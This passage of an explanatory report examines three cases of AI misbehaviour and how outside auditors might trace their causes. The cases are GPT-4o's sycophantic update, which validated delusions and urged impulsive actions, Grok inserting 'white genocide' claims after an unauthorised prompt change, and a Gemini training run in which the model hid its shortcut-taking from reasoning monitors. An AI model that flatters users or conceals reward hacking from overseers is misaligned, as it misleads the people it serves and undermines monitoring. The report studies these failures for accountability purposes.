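Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Genadi and colleagues measured a much narrower range of behaviour in their sycophancy experiments. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

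OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. The new model did well on the automated tests, but none of those used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in them.

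The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before every conversation. OpenAI says this reduced much of the harm but gives no measurements. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

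### Grok: prompting

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. Journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed the claim that white farmers there face genocide. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's explanation that, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt that directed it "to provide a specific response on a political topic".

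Grok brought up "white genocide" in replies to questions about a baseball player's salary, cuts to Medicaid and the renaming of a streaming service, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. When users asked Grok about its instructions, it produced text telling it to accept the claim of "white genocide" as real and to reflect that view "even if the query is unrelated". *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* quotes this text but warns that a chatbot is not a reliable source about itself. If the text was genuine, Grok was following its instructions when it changed the subject, and the spread to unrelated questions may have been deliberate.

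The change seems to have controlled Grok's topic better than its stance. In the reply about the baseball player's salary, Grok called the claim "highly debated" and attributed the supporting arguments to other people. Grok also questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust around that time, but The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI did not say whether the same change was responsible.

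Grok's replies on X are public, so users noticed quickly. The irrelevant replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks on changes to them and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It did not identify the person responsible or disclose the altered text. In February, it had blamed an employee for a prompt change that briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation.

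### Gemini: a penalty on written reasoning

Google has described a related problem in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for reward hacking, which means earning a high training score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In this run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

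Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

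If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have increased from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Counting the suspicious words would therefore have been badly misleading, because the model wrote much less about shortcuts while taking more of them.

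Unlike the three public cases, Google's had a similar run for comparison, in which the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning. The frequency of these words stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. Google found the effect by analysing the run afterwards and had no product to repair. Similar accidents have happened elsewhere, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

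### Parameter editing in products

None of the companies mentions targeted parameter editing in its account of these cases. Companies rarely describe every step in preparing a model, so some products may use editing, but the public evidence for it comes from laboratory experiments.

A company can correct a model's outdated facts through its system prompt instead of editing its parameters. Platformer reports that Drew Breunig reviewed Claude's 17,000-word system prompt and found many short additions that fixed problems discovered after release. Anthropic added one to say that Donald Trump was president, because Claude's training data ended in October 2024. Updating a president's name is the standard example of a use for parameter editing. The added sentence takes a little processing in every conversation, but the company can test it immediately and delete it when a newer model makes it unnecessary.

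Token-score control has a clearer precedent in products. Camargo points to text watermarking, in which software slightly favours certain tokens according to a secret pattern so that a detector can recognise the text as machine-written. Google's version, SynthID-Text, was designed for large-scale use. Watermarking shows that a company can adjust token scores continuously without an obvious loss of quality, although it is not meant to change a model's stance or topic.

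### Can outsiders tell which method a company used?

While Grok was still producing its irrelevant replies, outsiders tried to work out the cause. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, compared the replies with Golden Gate Claude's and wrote that there was "no other reasonable explanation" than the same kind of steering. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media he thought xAI was simply adding text in front of users' questions (*Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, 2025, reproduced in the AI Incident Database). xAI's statement supports Guzdial's explanation, but the replies were compatible with both.

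Camargo argues that outputs alone can never settle such a question in general. Let P be a model's own probability for each possible next token and Q the probability that users actually encounter. In the token-score rule, a developer can choose

s = (1/λ) log(Q/P)

The rule multiplies each P by exp(λs), which is Q/P, so the result is exactly Q. Another developer could train a model that produces Q without any intervention. In the earlier tax example, one company could use token scores to change the probabilities of "No", "Perhaps" and "Yes" from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. A second company could fine-tune its model to give the new probabilities directly. If the two systems gave the same probabilities on every request, nobody could tell them apart by their answers, however many they collected. Camargo extends the conclusion, less formally, to hidden prompts, retrieved documents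 and activation steering.

The proof shows that two systems can match perfectly, but real ones may not. It lets the developer set s to any value for every token in every context, which is far more freedom than a practical method such as SWAI allows with its fixed table of word scores. Hidden prompts sometimes leak, so outputs can make one explanation more likely than another, although Kellogg's confident mistake shows the danger of relying on a resemblance. Camargo also accepts that response times and token probabilities can provide clues, and does not claim that any major provider secretly steers its models for political or commercial purposes.

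A model's name does not fully identify the system being tested. Within about a week in April 2025, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred to the old weights, then the new weights, then the new weights with a revised prompt, and then the old weights again. Outside testers measuring its sycophancy would need to record the date, and ideally the configuration, for their results to be interpretable.

#### What more access would reveal

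Different kinds of access would answer different parts of the question:

| Access | What an auditor could learn | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether answers consistently favour one side | Which part of the system is responsible |
| An unsteered copy | How far the product departs from it, and on which subjects | Whether the weights, the prompt or another control causes the difference |
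| Current and earlier weights | Whether the weights changed, and where | Whether that change causes the behaviour |
| Logs | Which prompts and controls were active at a given time | Whether the logs are complete |
| Permission to switch parts off | Whether the behaviour stops without a particular part | How several parts interact |

The auditor can compare the steered system with an unsteered copy. One measure Camargo suggests is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For the tax example it is (0.58 + 0 + 0.58)/2 = 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many commercial services return only text, so an auditor would have to estimate the difference from repeated answers, and would need many of them if the control is subtle. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 55 percent in answers that favour the tax,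 with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs nearly 1,600 answers from each system.

An auditor with the weights could run the model without the company's prompt or other controls. If the behaviour persisted, the weights alone would be enough to produce it. The auditor could often also tell an edit from a fine-tune by comparing the weights with an earlier copy. ROME makes a rank-one change to a single matrix, while full fine-tuning usually changes almost all of them. This method would fail if the training had been confined to one matrix. Finding an edit also would not prove that it still had an effect, as the results of Glass and colleagues show.

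Logs would have been the most direct evidence in the Grok case, because they could have shown the prompt's text before and after 3:15 a.m. But a company controls its own logs, and xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its review process. Camargo therefore proposes tamper-evident logs and attestation, in which secure hardware signs a record of the weights, controls and software in use at a given time. An auditor could then check that the company was running the system it had declared, though someone would still have to judge whether that system was politically fair.

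Switching parts off one at a time is the best test of cause, but it can mislead when several changes work together. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o each looked beneficial before the company combined them. An auditor who removed only the user ratings might find less sycophancy and blame the ratings for all of it, even if they were harmless without the other changes. Testing combinations would avoid this mistake, but ten on-or-off changes give 1,024 combinations, and testing a change to training can require retraining the model.
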